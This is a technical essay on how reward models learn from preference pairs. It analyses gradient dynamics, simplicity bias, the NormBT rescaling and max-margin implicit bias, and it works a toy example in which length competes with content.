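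When training also updates the backbone, it can strengthen a weak feature or combine several into a new one. It still has to start from what the pretrained layers compute, and the formatting detectors that Sun and colleagues carried over from the language model show that some of those features remain usable after reward training. It is less clear how the log-probabilities relate to reward scores. A language model computes the probability of "love" from its representation of the text before the word, while the reward head reads the representation after it, so the two need not agree. After reading a word, the network may encode how expected that word was. Reward models should then generally favour text that is typical of their own base model, but Fein and colleagues found almost no sign of this in the two Qwen-based models for which they could check. Reward models may instead inherit the associations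 of particular words, which would affect both what a model is likely to say and which responses its representations place close together. Christian and colleagues leave the question to future work on the network's internals.

On this account, the number of pairs needed to remove an inherited preference depends on what the pairs contain. General collections probably include few pairs in which one response stresses achievement, the other stresses relationships, and the rest is equal, so most of their 100,000 comparisons would have little effect on that preference. Far fewer pairs might be enough if they were written to contrast the two. Bharadwaj and colleagues used such targeted pairs to change their models' preferences for length, jargon and vagueness, but nobody has tried this for agency and communion.

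## Which features training picks up first

Training adjusts a reward model through a limited number of small updates. One pass through 80,000 preference pairs in batches of 256, for example, takes only about 310 updates. Some features gain weight much sooner than others, and a slow one can end training with much less weight than the annotators' choices would justify.

### The gradient of one pair

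For a pair with difference vector $d$ and reward gap $g = w \cdot d$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$. Its slope with respect to the gap is $-\sigma(-g)$, and the slope of the gap with respect to the head $w$ is $d$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_w \ell = -\sigma(-g)\,d,$$

so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta\,\sigma(-g)\,d$ to the head.

The prediction error $\sigma(-g)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the choice the annotator did not make. It is 0.5 when the model scores both responses equally, 0.05 when it ranks them correctly with a gap of 3, and 0.95 when it ranks them incorrectly with a gap of 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, describes this weighting as "a form of implicit hard-example mining", because pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently contribute little.

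The size of the update also depends on the length of $d$, independently of the error. The step raises the pair's own gap by $\eta\,\sigma(-g)\,\|d\|^2$. If two pairs have the same error but the responses in one are three times as far apart, that pair's gap grows nine times as much. The step also changes the gap of every other pair $j$ by $\eta\,\sigma(-g)\,d \cdot d_j$, so the gap grows for pairs whose difference vectors point in a similar direction to $d$ and shrinks for those that point the other way.

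### The first step follows the average difference

Suppose the head starts at zero. Every gap is then zero and every error is one half, so the first step on all $n$ pairs gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d_i.$$

Early in training, the head points along the average difference vector, so each feature's weight is proportional to its average gap between chosen and rejected responses. If a feature differs by $s$ in a fraction $f$ of the pairs, and favours the chosen response in a fraction $p$ of those, its average gap is $f(2p-1)s$. Starting from small random weights changes little, because the two responses in each pair still get nearly equal rewards.

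Scale counts twice in the rankings because a feature's weight is proportional to the difference $s$, and its effect on a reward gap is that weight times $s$. The effect is therefore proportional to $f(2p-1)s^2$. Suppose annotators favour a surface feature only 60% of the time and a mark of quality every time, and both features differ in every pair. After the first step, the surface feature determines which response scores higher when the two conflict if it moves the representation more than about 2.2 times as far as the mark of quality does.

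In the dataset of ten pairs, the average difference in content is 1 and the average difference in length is $(9 \times 3 - 3)/10 = 2.4$. The first step therefore gives content and length weights in the ratio 1 to 2.4. The nine pairs in which the chosen response is longer get gaps proportional to $1 + 7.2 = 8.2$. The tenth, in which content and length conflict, gets $1 - 7.2 = -6.2$, so the model misranks it at the start of training.

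Continuing with a learning rate of 0.1 gives approximately these values:

| Step | Weight on content | Weight on length | Gap in the nine pairs | Gap in the tenth pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 2.1 | −1.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

The tenth pair gets worse for 16 steps and takes about 100 to recover. It recovers because of the error factor. By step 16, the error is 0.11 in each of the other nine pairs and 0.78 in the tenth, which is large enough to offset the pull of the nine.

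Adam rescales each coordinate, which weakens the effect of scale but does not remove it. Its first step would give content and length equal weights, and the model would still rank the tenth pair incorrectly, with a gap proportional to $1 - 3 = -2$.

### How long a small feature takes

The delay can be long, as the earlier example shows. Length moved the representation by 10 units and a factual error moved it by only 0.5, and the head needed a weight of 0.04 for length and 4.4 for correctness.

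While the gaps are small, $\sigma(-g)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{g}{4}$. The weight $v$ of a feature that differs in every pair, independently of the others, then changes at a rate of approximately

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{(2p-1)\,s}{2} - \frac{s^2}{4}\,v,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The weight approaches its target over a time proportional to $4/s^2$, so length, with a scale 20 times as large, settles about 400 times as fast. By the time length is within 5% of its target, correctness has reached roughly half a percent of its own. A much higher learning rate is no remedy, because the weight on length would begin to overshoot and oscillate.

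This example uses invented sizes and keeps the backbone fixed. But it shows how a reward model can rank mainly by length if its training stops early, even when the comparison data justify a large weight on correctness and a tiny one on length.

### Pairs that lie far apart

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, extend the analysis from the head to the whole network. They call the length of the difference vector, $\|d\|$, the representation distance of the pair. For the head, the size of the gradient is exactly the prediction error times this distance. For all the parameters together they derive an upper bound,

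$$\|\nabla \ell\| \le \sigma(-g)\cdot k\,\|d\|, \qquad k = \sqrt{1 + (L\,\|w\|)^2}.$$

The bound assumes that when two responses have similar representations, small changes to the backbone affect those representations in similar ways, with $L$ limiting the difference. This is a strong assumption because it implies that if two different texts had the same representation, every change to the backbone would affect them identically, and training could never separate them. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't show whether pairs with very different representations get large updates.

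The relationship still seems to hold roughly. Xie and colleagues compared the representation distance with the full gradient of the reward gap, which includes the backbone. The correlation was 0.93 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 after some training.

They also sorted pairs into bins with nearly the same prediction error and found that, within each bin, the gradient grew with the distance. This must hold for the head by arithmetic, so the test is informative only about the backbone.

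They then compared the four categories of RewardBench. Reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient, while the two responses in safety and chat pairs were much farther apart. A typical safety pair contains a refusal and a full answer to a harmful request, which have almost no text in common. In one reasoning pair, two Go programs for finding the largest prime factor differ by a single letter, because the wrong one tests whether $n$ is prime instead of $j$. If the model is equally wrong about both pairs, it learns much less from the pair of programs.

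### Rescaling the updates

The proposed remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\mu}{\|d\| + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats this weight as a fixed number, so the model cannot lower its loss by pushing representations apart. In the head, the size of each update then depends almost entirely on the prediction error.

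Xie and colleagues trained the two base models on 80,000 pairs from each of two collections. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that the resulting reward models ranked correctly.

| Training data and base model | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average of four categories, ordinary loss | Average of four categories, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, Gemma | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
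| Unified-Feedback, Llama | 71.7 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Skywork, Gemma | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Skywork, Llama | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

(The paper prints 75.24 as the ordinary average for Llama on Unified-Feedback, but its four category scores average 74.70.)

The improvement is mostly in reasoning, as the analysis predicts. Over five random seeds on a smaller training set, reasoning improved by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, while the other three categories each changed by about half a point or less. Among pairs on which the two kinds of model disagreed, NormBT's advantage was greatest when the responses were close together.

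None of the alternatives did as well as NormBT for Gemma on Unified-Feedback. Two of them used labelled margins, the annotators' ratings of how much better the chosen response is. Subtracting the margin from the reward gap lowered the average to 71.2, and multiplying the loss by it gave 72.5. Label smoothing, which makes the training targets less certain, gave 70.0. Ordinary gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, raised reasoning accuracy to 78.0, about half of NormBT's gain, so part of NormBT's benefit may come from limiting the largest updates. The overall step size matters too, since NormBT without the running average scored 65.0 in reasoning, ten points below the ordinary loss.

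NormBT changes how much each pair counts relative to the others, but not how much each feature counts within a pair. All ten difference vectors here have norm $\sqrt{10}$, so NormBT weights the pairs equally and still misranks the tenth after the first step. NormBT would help if the data also contained pairs with the same difference in content and no difference in response length. Their difference vectors would have norm 1, so NormBT would increase their influence about threefold relative to the others.

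This may explain why NormBT did little to reduce the effect of style. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, NormBT raised accuracy only from 29.5% to 32.5%. Accuracy on RM-Bench's code questions stayed at 50%, so the gain on RewardBench's reasoning pairs did not carry over to them.

Responses can also lie close together because they are about equally good. NormBT then amplifies the effect of a label that may be arbitrary. Xie and colleagues used curated data without tied ratings, where this problem is smaller than in noisier data.

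### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Several years earlier, research on ordinary classifiers had reported strong effects of learning order. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the label. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. In one dataset, each image showed a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs did not change their outputs, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

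The preference persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In a synthetic dataset, small networks used a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored complex ones that were always right. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks learned the complex ones perfectly.

The average-difference result explains part of this. In the dataset that Shah and colleagues analyse mathematically, the simple feature is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, while the complex feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. If the two outer values are equally common, the complex feature has the same average in both classes, so a first step along the average difference gives it no weight. *Position* (2026) cites a similar order in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which learn differences between class averages before more complicated statistics.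 It also raises the possibility that the bias is really towards frequent patterns, which are often simple.

In gradient starvation, learning one feature slows the learning of another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Once a strong feature lets the network classify an example correctly, the error on that example shrinks, and so does the gradient for every other feature in it.

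The ten pairs show the same effect. At step 16, the gradient on the content weight is 0.18, but it would be 0.40 with the same content weight and no weight on length. The weight on length has already reduced the error on the nine common pairs, so there is less left for content to reduce.

Pezeshki and colleagues say one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They prove this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a two-class problem with a small penalty on the weights. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters, an approximation that suits very wide networks. As a remedy, they penalise the network's squared output instead of its weights. In a reward model, the corresponding penalty would apply to the squared reward gap.

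Both papers studied classifiers, mostly on synthetic data and images, and nobody appears to have tested either result directly on reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same form as the two-class loss in the gradient starvation analysis, so that mechanism should carry over. The extreme form of simplicity bias may not, because a reward model starts from a pretrained network that already represents many complex features in an accessible form. Even classifiers do not always end up relying on the feature they learn first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) mentions image networks that learn colour first but come to rely on shape.

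### Reward gaps after a limited number of steps

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, follow the reward gaps directly through early training. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an implicit reward model on the same kind of loss. In their simplest case, each response is a single token and only the network's output layer changes. The gap of pair $j$ then grows at a rate proportional to

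$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-g_i)\; u_i \cdot u_j\; z_i \cdot z_j,$$

where $z_i$ is the representation of the prompt and $u_i$ records which token annotators chose and which they rejected. For an explicit reward head with a fixed backbone, $d_i \cdot d_j$ takes the place of the last two factors. In both cases a pair learns from other pairs in proportion to their error and their similarity to it.

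The theorem assumes $K$ distinct values, such as risk aversion or open-mindedness, that are equally common and equally large. Each has its own direction in the representation, at right angles to the others. With enough examples of each value, every training gap grows at a roughly steady rate proportional to $1/K$. By the end of the period the theorem covers, all the gaps are between 0.03 and 1.10 with high probability. The model therefore ranks every training pair correctly while its predicted probabilities are still between 51% and 75%.

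The factor $1/K$ comes from frequency. A value that matters in only one pair out of ten receives a tenth of the updates. The theorem leaves out scale, because all its values are equally large, and it contains no surface feature that conflicts with them. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) comes closer to covering scale. It proves an upper bound on how fast DPO can change the output weights, and the bound is higher for behaviours whose positive and negative examples are easier to tell apart. In its experiments, the weights did change faster for those behaviours.

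Neither analysis covers an explicit reward model that learns new features from preference pairs. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) does study feature learning, but it assumes that the model learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons and that the true reward depends on a single direction, so no two features compete.

### Large surface differences before small errors

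Under the gradient account, reward models should learn large, common surface differences before small but decisive errors. Length and formatting differ in most pairs and probably move the representation a long way, whereas a wrong variable in a program is rare and moves it very little. How far length and formatting move the representation is uncertain because Xie and colleagues measured the total distance between responses, which does not show how much comes from either feature.

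Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model made confident mistakes on pairs where the chosen response was shorter, which fits the prediction. But they averaged their measurements over several passes through the data, so their results don't show the order in which the model learned different features.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, provide some evidence about when reward models come to rely on surface cues. They used simple rules to remove cues such as formatting from the chosen response, measured how much the reward gap changed, and gave less weight to pairs with large changes. When they recomputed these weights throughout training, a reward model based on Qwen3-4B ranked 50.0% of RM-Bench's Hard pairs correctly, compared with 41.3% for ordinary training and 38.5% when the weights were computed before training. They conclude that reliance on surface cues develops during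 training, so early measurements identify the wrong pairs.

That fits the gradient account, but another of their results fits it less well. If the model picked up surface features almost at once, a single measurement after a short warm-up should have identified the right pairs. But weights computed at that point gave 40.2%, slightly worse than ordinary training. The model's reliance on surface cues may keep changing long after the first few steps, or fixed weights may hurt training by suppressing the same useful pairs for the rest of the run.

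Researchers could test this directly by saving copies of a reward model during training and using double rewrites to measure how heavily each copy weights length, formatting and correctness. If the gradient account is right, the effect of length should level off early while the effect of correctness keeps growing, so longer training on the same pairs should improve the balance between them. Work on classifiers gives some reason to doubt this. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found that on some datasets the bias towards simple features becomes stronger late in training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that networks given more data move from simple shortcuts to complex features, but only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. Training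 longer on the same pairs may therefore have a different effect from training on new ones.

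## Where gradient descent ends up: the margin-maximisation account

If one reward head ranks every pair in a fixed set of preference pairs correctly, many others do too, and all of them can bring the Bradley-Terry loss arbitrarily close to zero. Even so, if training continued indefinitely, gradient descent would approach one particular direction. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved this for logistic regression. The theorem applies directly to a reward head on a fixed backbone, because such a head is a logistic regression on difference vectors. Depending on the training pairs, that direction can ignore a surface feature completely or rely on it more than on content.

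### A loss with no minimum

The theorem assumes separable data, which for a fixed backbone means that some head $w_*$ gives every training pair a positive reward gap. The product of this head with the gradient of the loss at any other head $w$ is

$$w_* \cdot \nabla L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(-w\cdot d_i)\; w_*\cdot d_i.$$

Every term in the sum is positive, so the product is always negative and the gradient is never zero. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite head. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent still drives the loss towards zero, which requires every gap, and therefore the head itself, to grow without limit.

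In the earlier example of a 60% preference for longer responses, the conflicting labels stopped the weight on length at 0.405. With separable data, the weights keep growing, and the log-odds of the annotators' choices no longer determine them.

Multiplying a head by a positive number does not change how it ranks responses, so the rankings depend only on its direction, $w/\|w\|$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as a stage in which the norm grows while the direction slowly rotates.

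### The closest pairs take over

We can write the head as $Rv$, where $v$ is a unit vector and $R$ is the norm. Each pair moves the head along its difference vector $d$ in proportion to the pair's prediction error, $\sigma(-R\,v\cdot d)$. Once the reward gaps $R\,v\cdot d$ are large, this error is almost exactly $e^{-R\,v\cdot d}$.

Take two pairs whose difference vectors are equally long, with $v \cdot d = 1$ for one and $1.5$ for the other. At $R = 2$, the pair with the smaller gap pulls about two and a half times as hard. At $R = 20$, it pulls 22,000 times as hard. Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general ratio between the pulls of pairs $i$ and $j$:

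$$\frac{\|d_i\|}{\|d_j\|}\,\exp\!\big(-R\,(v\cdot d_i - v\cdot d_j)\big).$$

The length of a pair's difference vector only scales its contribution to the gradient by a constant factor, which the exponential eventually outweighs. So the pairs with the smallest gaps, called the support vectors, eventually supply nearly all of the head's further growth, even if they are rare and their responses lie close together.

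Because the head grows without limit, everything it picked up earlier becomes a vanishing share of it, including its initial value. The limiting direction must then be a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Scale it so that the smallest gap is 1, and call the result $\hat w$:

$$\hat w = \sum_i \alpha_i d_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_i = 0 \text{ whenever } \hat w\cdot d_i > 1.$$

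A head that meets these conditions is the solution to the max-margin problem,

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot d_i \ge 1 \text{ for every pair } i.$$

Sutherland gives a short proof. Let $u$ be any other head that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. Then $\hat w\cdot u = \sum_i \alpha_i\, d_i\cdot u \ge \sum_i \alpha_i$. Because $\alpha_i$ is zero except where the gap under $\hat w$ is exactly 1, $\hat w\cdot\hat w = \sum_i \alpha_i$, so $\hat w\cdot u \ge \|\hat w\|^2$. The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so $u$ is at least as long as $\hat w$.

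The name comes from an equivalent description of $\hat w$. Among all heads of length one, the one pointing in the direction of $\hat w$ has the largest minimum gap, $1/\|\hat w\|$. This gap is called the geometric margin and is unrelated to the margins that annotators label.

The sketch takes for granted that the direction settles down. Soudry and colleagues prove that it does, and that after $t$ steps

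$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The starting point affects only the remainder. The result needs a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, and plain gradient descent. Adam, for instance, can end up in a different direction.

The theorem fits reward heads unusually well. Soudry and colleagues multiply each input by its label so that every example counts as positive. Subtracting the rejected response's features from those of the chosen response has the same effect. They also leave out the intercept, because including it in the usual way changes which solution gradient descent approaches. In a reward model, the intercept $b$ has already cancelled in the subtraction.

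### The theorem applied to reward models

Razin and colleagues use the theorem to predict how an explicit reward model ranks unseen responses. They assume that the backbone is fixed, the training responses are one token long, and some head ranks all the training pairs correctly. Let $u^*$ be the max-margin solution for the training pairs' difference vectors. Then, for any finite set of test pairs made of new one-token responses, after enough training the model correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly.

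The restriction to one token matters mainly for the theorem's comparison with implicit reward models. The argument for the explicit head uses only the difference vectors, so it should hold for responses of any length. However, the guarantee is conditional, and if $u^*$ relies on length, the theorem predicts that the trained model will too.

Razin and colleagues tested whether $u^*$ generalises in practice, using prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement and four rejected ones that express disagreement, then paraphrased them. Explicit reward models trained on the original wording ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The max-margin solution also ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly with representations from instruction-tuned models, and roughly 97% with those from base models.

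That result is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence for the margin account because the task is too easy. Agreement and disagreement are probably far apart in the representation, and no surface feature competes with them. The average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which the head follows at the start of training, might well rank the paraphrases just as accurately. The check also compares only rankings, so it doesn't measure whether the trained head points along $u^*$.

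### The original ten pairs: no weight on length

The dataset of ten preference pairs makes the two predictions easy to tell apart. Its difference vectors are $(1,3)$ for nine pairs and $(1,-3)$ for the tenth, with content first and length second. The max-margin problem has only two distinct constraints,

$$a + 3b \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad a - 3b \ge 1.$$

Adding the two constraints gives $a \ge 1$, and the smallest head that satisfies both is $(1, 0)$. This head gives length no weight, even though length favours the chosen response in nine of the ten pairs. All ten gaps are exactly 1, and the tenth pair influences the solution as much as the other nine combined. This would still be true with 999,999 pairs of the common kind, because copies of a pair add no new constraint.

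Gradient descent takes a very long time to get there. The earlier run, with a learning rate of 0.1, had only just stopped misranking the tenth pair after 100 steps. Continuing it gives approximately these values:

| Steps | Weight on content | Weight on length | Length weight divided by content weight | Gap in the tenth pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
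| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 9.9 |

The weight on length settles at a nonzero value where the gradients from the nine common pairs and the tenth cancel. This requires $9e^{-(a+3b)} = e^{-(a-3b)}$, or $b = \tfrac16\ln 9 \approx 0.37$. Length loses its influence only because the weight on content keeps growing logarithmically with the number of steps. Going from 10,000 steps to a million cuts the relative weight on length by a little less than half.

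Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a spurious feature that agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the examples, in a dataset whose max-margin solution ignores it. After time $t$, its contribution relative to that of the reliable features is at most of the order of

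$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

The lower bound has the same $1/\ln t$ form, so the delay is real and grows with the imbalance in the data. In the ten pairs, $p$ is 0.9. Length's lasting contribution to each gap is $3b \approx 1.1$, which is exactly half of $\ln 9$.

### If length always favours the chosen response

Suppose now that the tenth pair is like the others, so that all ten difference vectors are $(1, 3)$. The smallest head with a gap of 1 points along that vector, and it is

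$$\frac{(1,3)}{1^2+3^2} = (0.1,\; 0.3).$$

Length gets three times the weight of content. A head that used content alone would also rank every pair correctly, but it would need a content weight of 1 to reach the same margin, which would make its weight vector about three times as long. The solution weights each feature in proportion to how much it differs between the responses.

On a new pair in which the better response is shorter by 3, this head gives a gap of $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so it scores the worse response higher. More training does not help, since every gradient points along $(1,3)$.

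The limit therefore relies mostly on length when there are only the nine agreeing pairs, but ignores length once the one exception is added. On this reasoning, a few pairs in which a short answer beats a long one could matter far more than their number suggests, but only if the head has no other way to fit them.

### If the head can memorise each pair

Real difference vectors have thousands of components, and many reflect details of one particular pair, such as its topic or an unusual phrase. To imitate this, we add a private direction for each of the ten original pairs, along which only that pair's responses differ, by 3. The head now has twelve weights, one for content, one for length and ten for the private directions.

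By symmetry, the nine common pairs share one coefficient $\alpha$ in the sum of support vectors, and the tenth has its own coefficient $\beta$. Then $a = 9\alpha + \beta$ and $b = 3(9\alpha - \beta)$, while a private direction adds $9\alpha$ or $9\beta$ to its own pair's gap. Setting all the gaps to 1 gives

$$99\alpha - 8\beta = 1, \qquad -72\alpha + 19\beta = 1,$$

so $\alpha \approx 0.021$ and $\beta \approx 0.131$. The shared weights are about 0.317 on content and 0.166 on length.

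The head ranks all ten training pairs correctly, but for different reasons. In the nine common pairs, content and length contribute 0.81 of the gap and the private directions contribute 0.19. In the tenth, content and length together contribute $0.317 - 0.497 \approx -0.18$, and the head ranks the pair correctly only because it has memorised it through the private direction, which contributes 1.18. A new pair in which length opposes content has no memorised direction, so its gap is about $-0.18$ and the model ranks it incorrectly.

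The squared norms of some alternative heads show why gradient descent ends up at this solution. Each alternative is the smallest head of its kind that gives every pair a gap of at least 1.

| Features that the head may use | Squared norm |
|---|---|
| Content only | 1.00 |
| Content and private directions | 0.53 |
| Length and private directions | 0.46 |
| Content, length and private directions | 0.32 |

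Even a head that ignores content completely has smaller weights overall than one that ignores length, although content is right in every pair and length is wrong in one. Content differs by only 1, so the head needs a large weight on it to produce a sizeable gap. Length produces the same gap with a third of the weight, and memorising the one exception adds less weight than the head saves on the other nine pairs.

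The outcome depends on the size of the private differences. If they measure 1 instead of 3, the shared weights are 0.79 and 0.06, and the new pair gets a gap of 0.62, so the model ranks it correctly while still giving length some weight. The model ranks the new pair wrongly once the private differences exceed about 2.3. As they grow further, all ten pairs get nearly equal coefficients, and the shared weights approach the ratio of 1 to 2.4 in the average difference vector. With enough room for memorisation, training therefore ends up favouring the same direction among the shared features as it did in its first step.

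Shrinking the difference in length helps. If responses differ in length by 1 and the private differences stay at 3, the new pair's gap is $+0.18$.

### Why larger classifiers relied more on shortcuts

The same trade-off appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of different widths to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blonde people in the data are men, so a network can get most of the labels right by relying on gender. The researchers recorded the error rate for the combination of hair colour and gender that a network classified least accurately.

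The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group in the test set. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, although their average error was lower. They classified the few blonde men in the training data correctly but often failed to recognise new ones, as with the tenth pair and its private direction.

Sagawa and colleagues studied a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that allow memorisation. The core feature predicts the label noisily, and the spurious feature indicates the group precisely. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the $n_{\min}$ minority examples, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all $n$ examples, because noise makes the core feature wrong or too weak on that fraction. The squared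 norm of the first classifier can be kept to at most a constant plus a multiple of $n_{\min}$, while that of the second is at least a multiple of $n$. When the minority is small enough, the classifier with the smallest norm therefore relies on the spurious feature.

The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least two thirds in the worst group only if the minority makes up at most one in 2,001 examples. In the paper's simulations, however, a minority of one in ten was enough to push the error to about 55%. The mechanism also differs slightly from the one in the ten pairs, where content is never wrong and is at a disadvantage only because it differs by less.

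They found that the large networks failed even though the training loss gave every group equal total weight. The limit explains this, because multiplying a pair's loss by a constant doesn't change the max-margin solution, for the same reason that the lengths of the difference vectors drop out of the final competition. In the version with private directions, counting the tenth pair nine times makes the first step ignore length, but the head still ends up at 0.317 and 0.166.

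Discarding data does change the solution. If only the tenth pair and one common pair remain, the shared weights become 0.18 on content and 0 on length. Sagawa and colleagues discarded photographs at random until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the best network trained on all the data. By the same reasoning, giving less weight to some of a reward model's training pairs can only work if training stops well short of the limit.

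### Why a perfectly reliable feature may not be enough

Sagawa and colleagues' core feature was noisy, so other evidence could improve their classifiers' predictions. Nagarajan and colleagues asked why classifiers rely on the background of a picture even when the object's shape always determines the label. Their simplest model has the same structure as the original ten pairs, and its max-margin solution ignores the background. Real classifiers must therefore rely on the background because of something this model leaves out.

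When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to features of handwritten digits, the norm of the solution grew with the number of training images, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. A classifier that uses only the shapes therefore needs a large norm $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ to fit all the images. If it can use the background for the majority, it needs the shapes only for the minority, which takes a much smaller norm $\|w_{\min}\|$. They call the difference between the two norms a geometric skew.

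For a background feature with values of $\pm1$, they show that its weight in the max-margin solution satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1.$$

If the two norms are equal, the upper bound is zero and the classifier does not rely on the background. If the minority needs only 4% of the norm, the classifier's weight on the background is at least 0.6, though the lower bound is informative only when the ratio of the norms is below a quarter. The ten pairs with private directions are skewed too. Without using length, a head of norm 0.32 can give the tenth pair a gap of 1, but giving all ten pairs that gap requires a norm of 0.73.

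*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the ten-pair example. In difference-vector form, each of its 1,000 training examples has a value of 1 for a perfectly reliable feature, a value of 10 or −10 for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and 298 components of random noise. A linear model trained on these examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Using the reliable feature alone would have given 100%. The model was right on about 90% of the new examples where the shortcut was right and 30% of those where it was wrong.

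The failure persisted after 50,000 passes through the data, with a training loss of around $10^{-9}$, so it was not just the result of stopping too early. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution itself has this flaw when the exceptions are few, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise components. In their proof, the solution's weights include the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors. This raises the gap of every exception by an amount proportional to the number of noise components $D$. The gaps of the other examples change by random amounts that grow only with $\sqrt{D}$, so the classifier can memorise the exceptions with comparatively little effect on the rest.

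The model can do this with fewer parameters than examples, which makes the result relevant to reward heads. A head with 4,096 inputs cannot give each of 80,000 preference pairs its own direction, but it may only need to memorise the exceptions. The theorem requires the dimension to be at least an unspecified constant times $k\log(3n)$, where $k$ is the number of exceptions among $n$ examples, so it is unclear how many the head could memorise. If the constant were 1, a head of this size could memorise about 330 exceptions, or 0.4% of the pairs, but the simulation showed the effect with fewer dimensions than a constant of 1 would require.

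Text may also have more structure than random noise. Pairs in which the shorter response wins could share another feature, such as a question that calls for a one-line answer. The head could then learn a general rule for those questions, which would be better than memorising each one.

### Early training and the limit compared

The two accounts predict that the head learns different things. The table gives the weight on length per unit of weight on content, and the limiting head's gap for a new pair whose better response is shorter by 3.

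| Version of the ten pairs | Length per unit of content after one step | Length per unit of content in the limit | Gap of the new pair in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Length always favours the chosen response | 3 | 3 | −0.80 |
| Each pair has a private direction | 2.4 | 0.52 | −0.18 |

After one gradient step, the model misranks the new pair in every version. Training to the limit corrects the ranking only in the original version. With private directions, longer training improves the balance between content and length, but never enough to rank the pair correctly.

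Duplicating the common pairs would increase the weight on length early in training but would not change the max-margin solution. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on image networks. They started with a dataset in which a colour or brightness cue was unrelated to the label, then duplicated the images where the cue agreed with the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the cue. The max-margin solution alone therefore cannot explain how these networks behaved, and the slow convergence towards it also matters.

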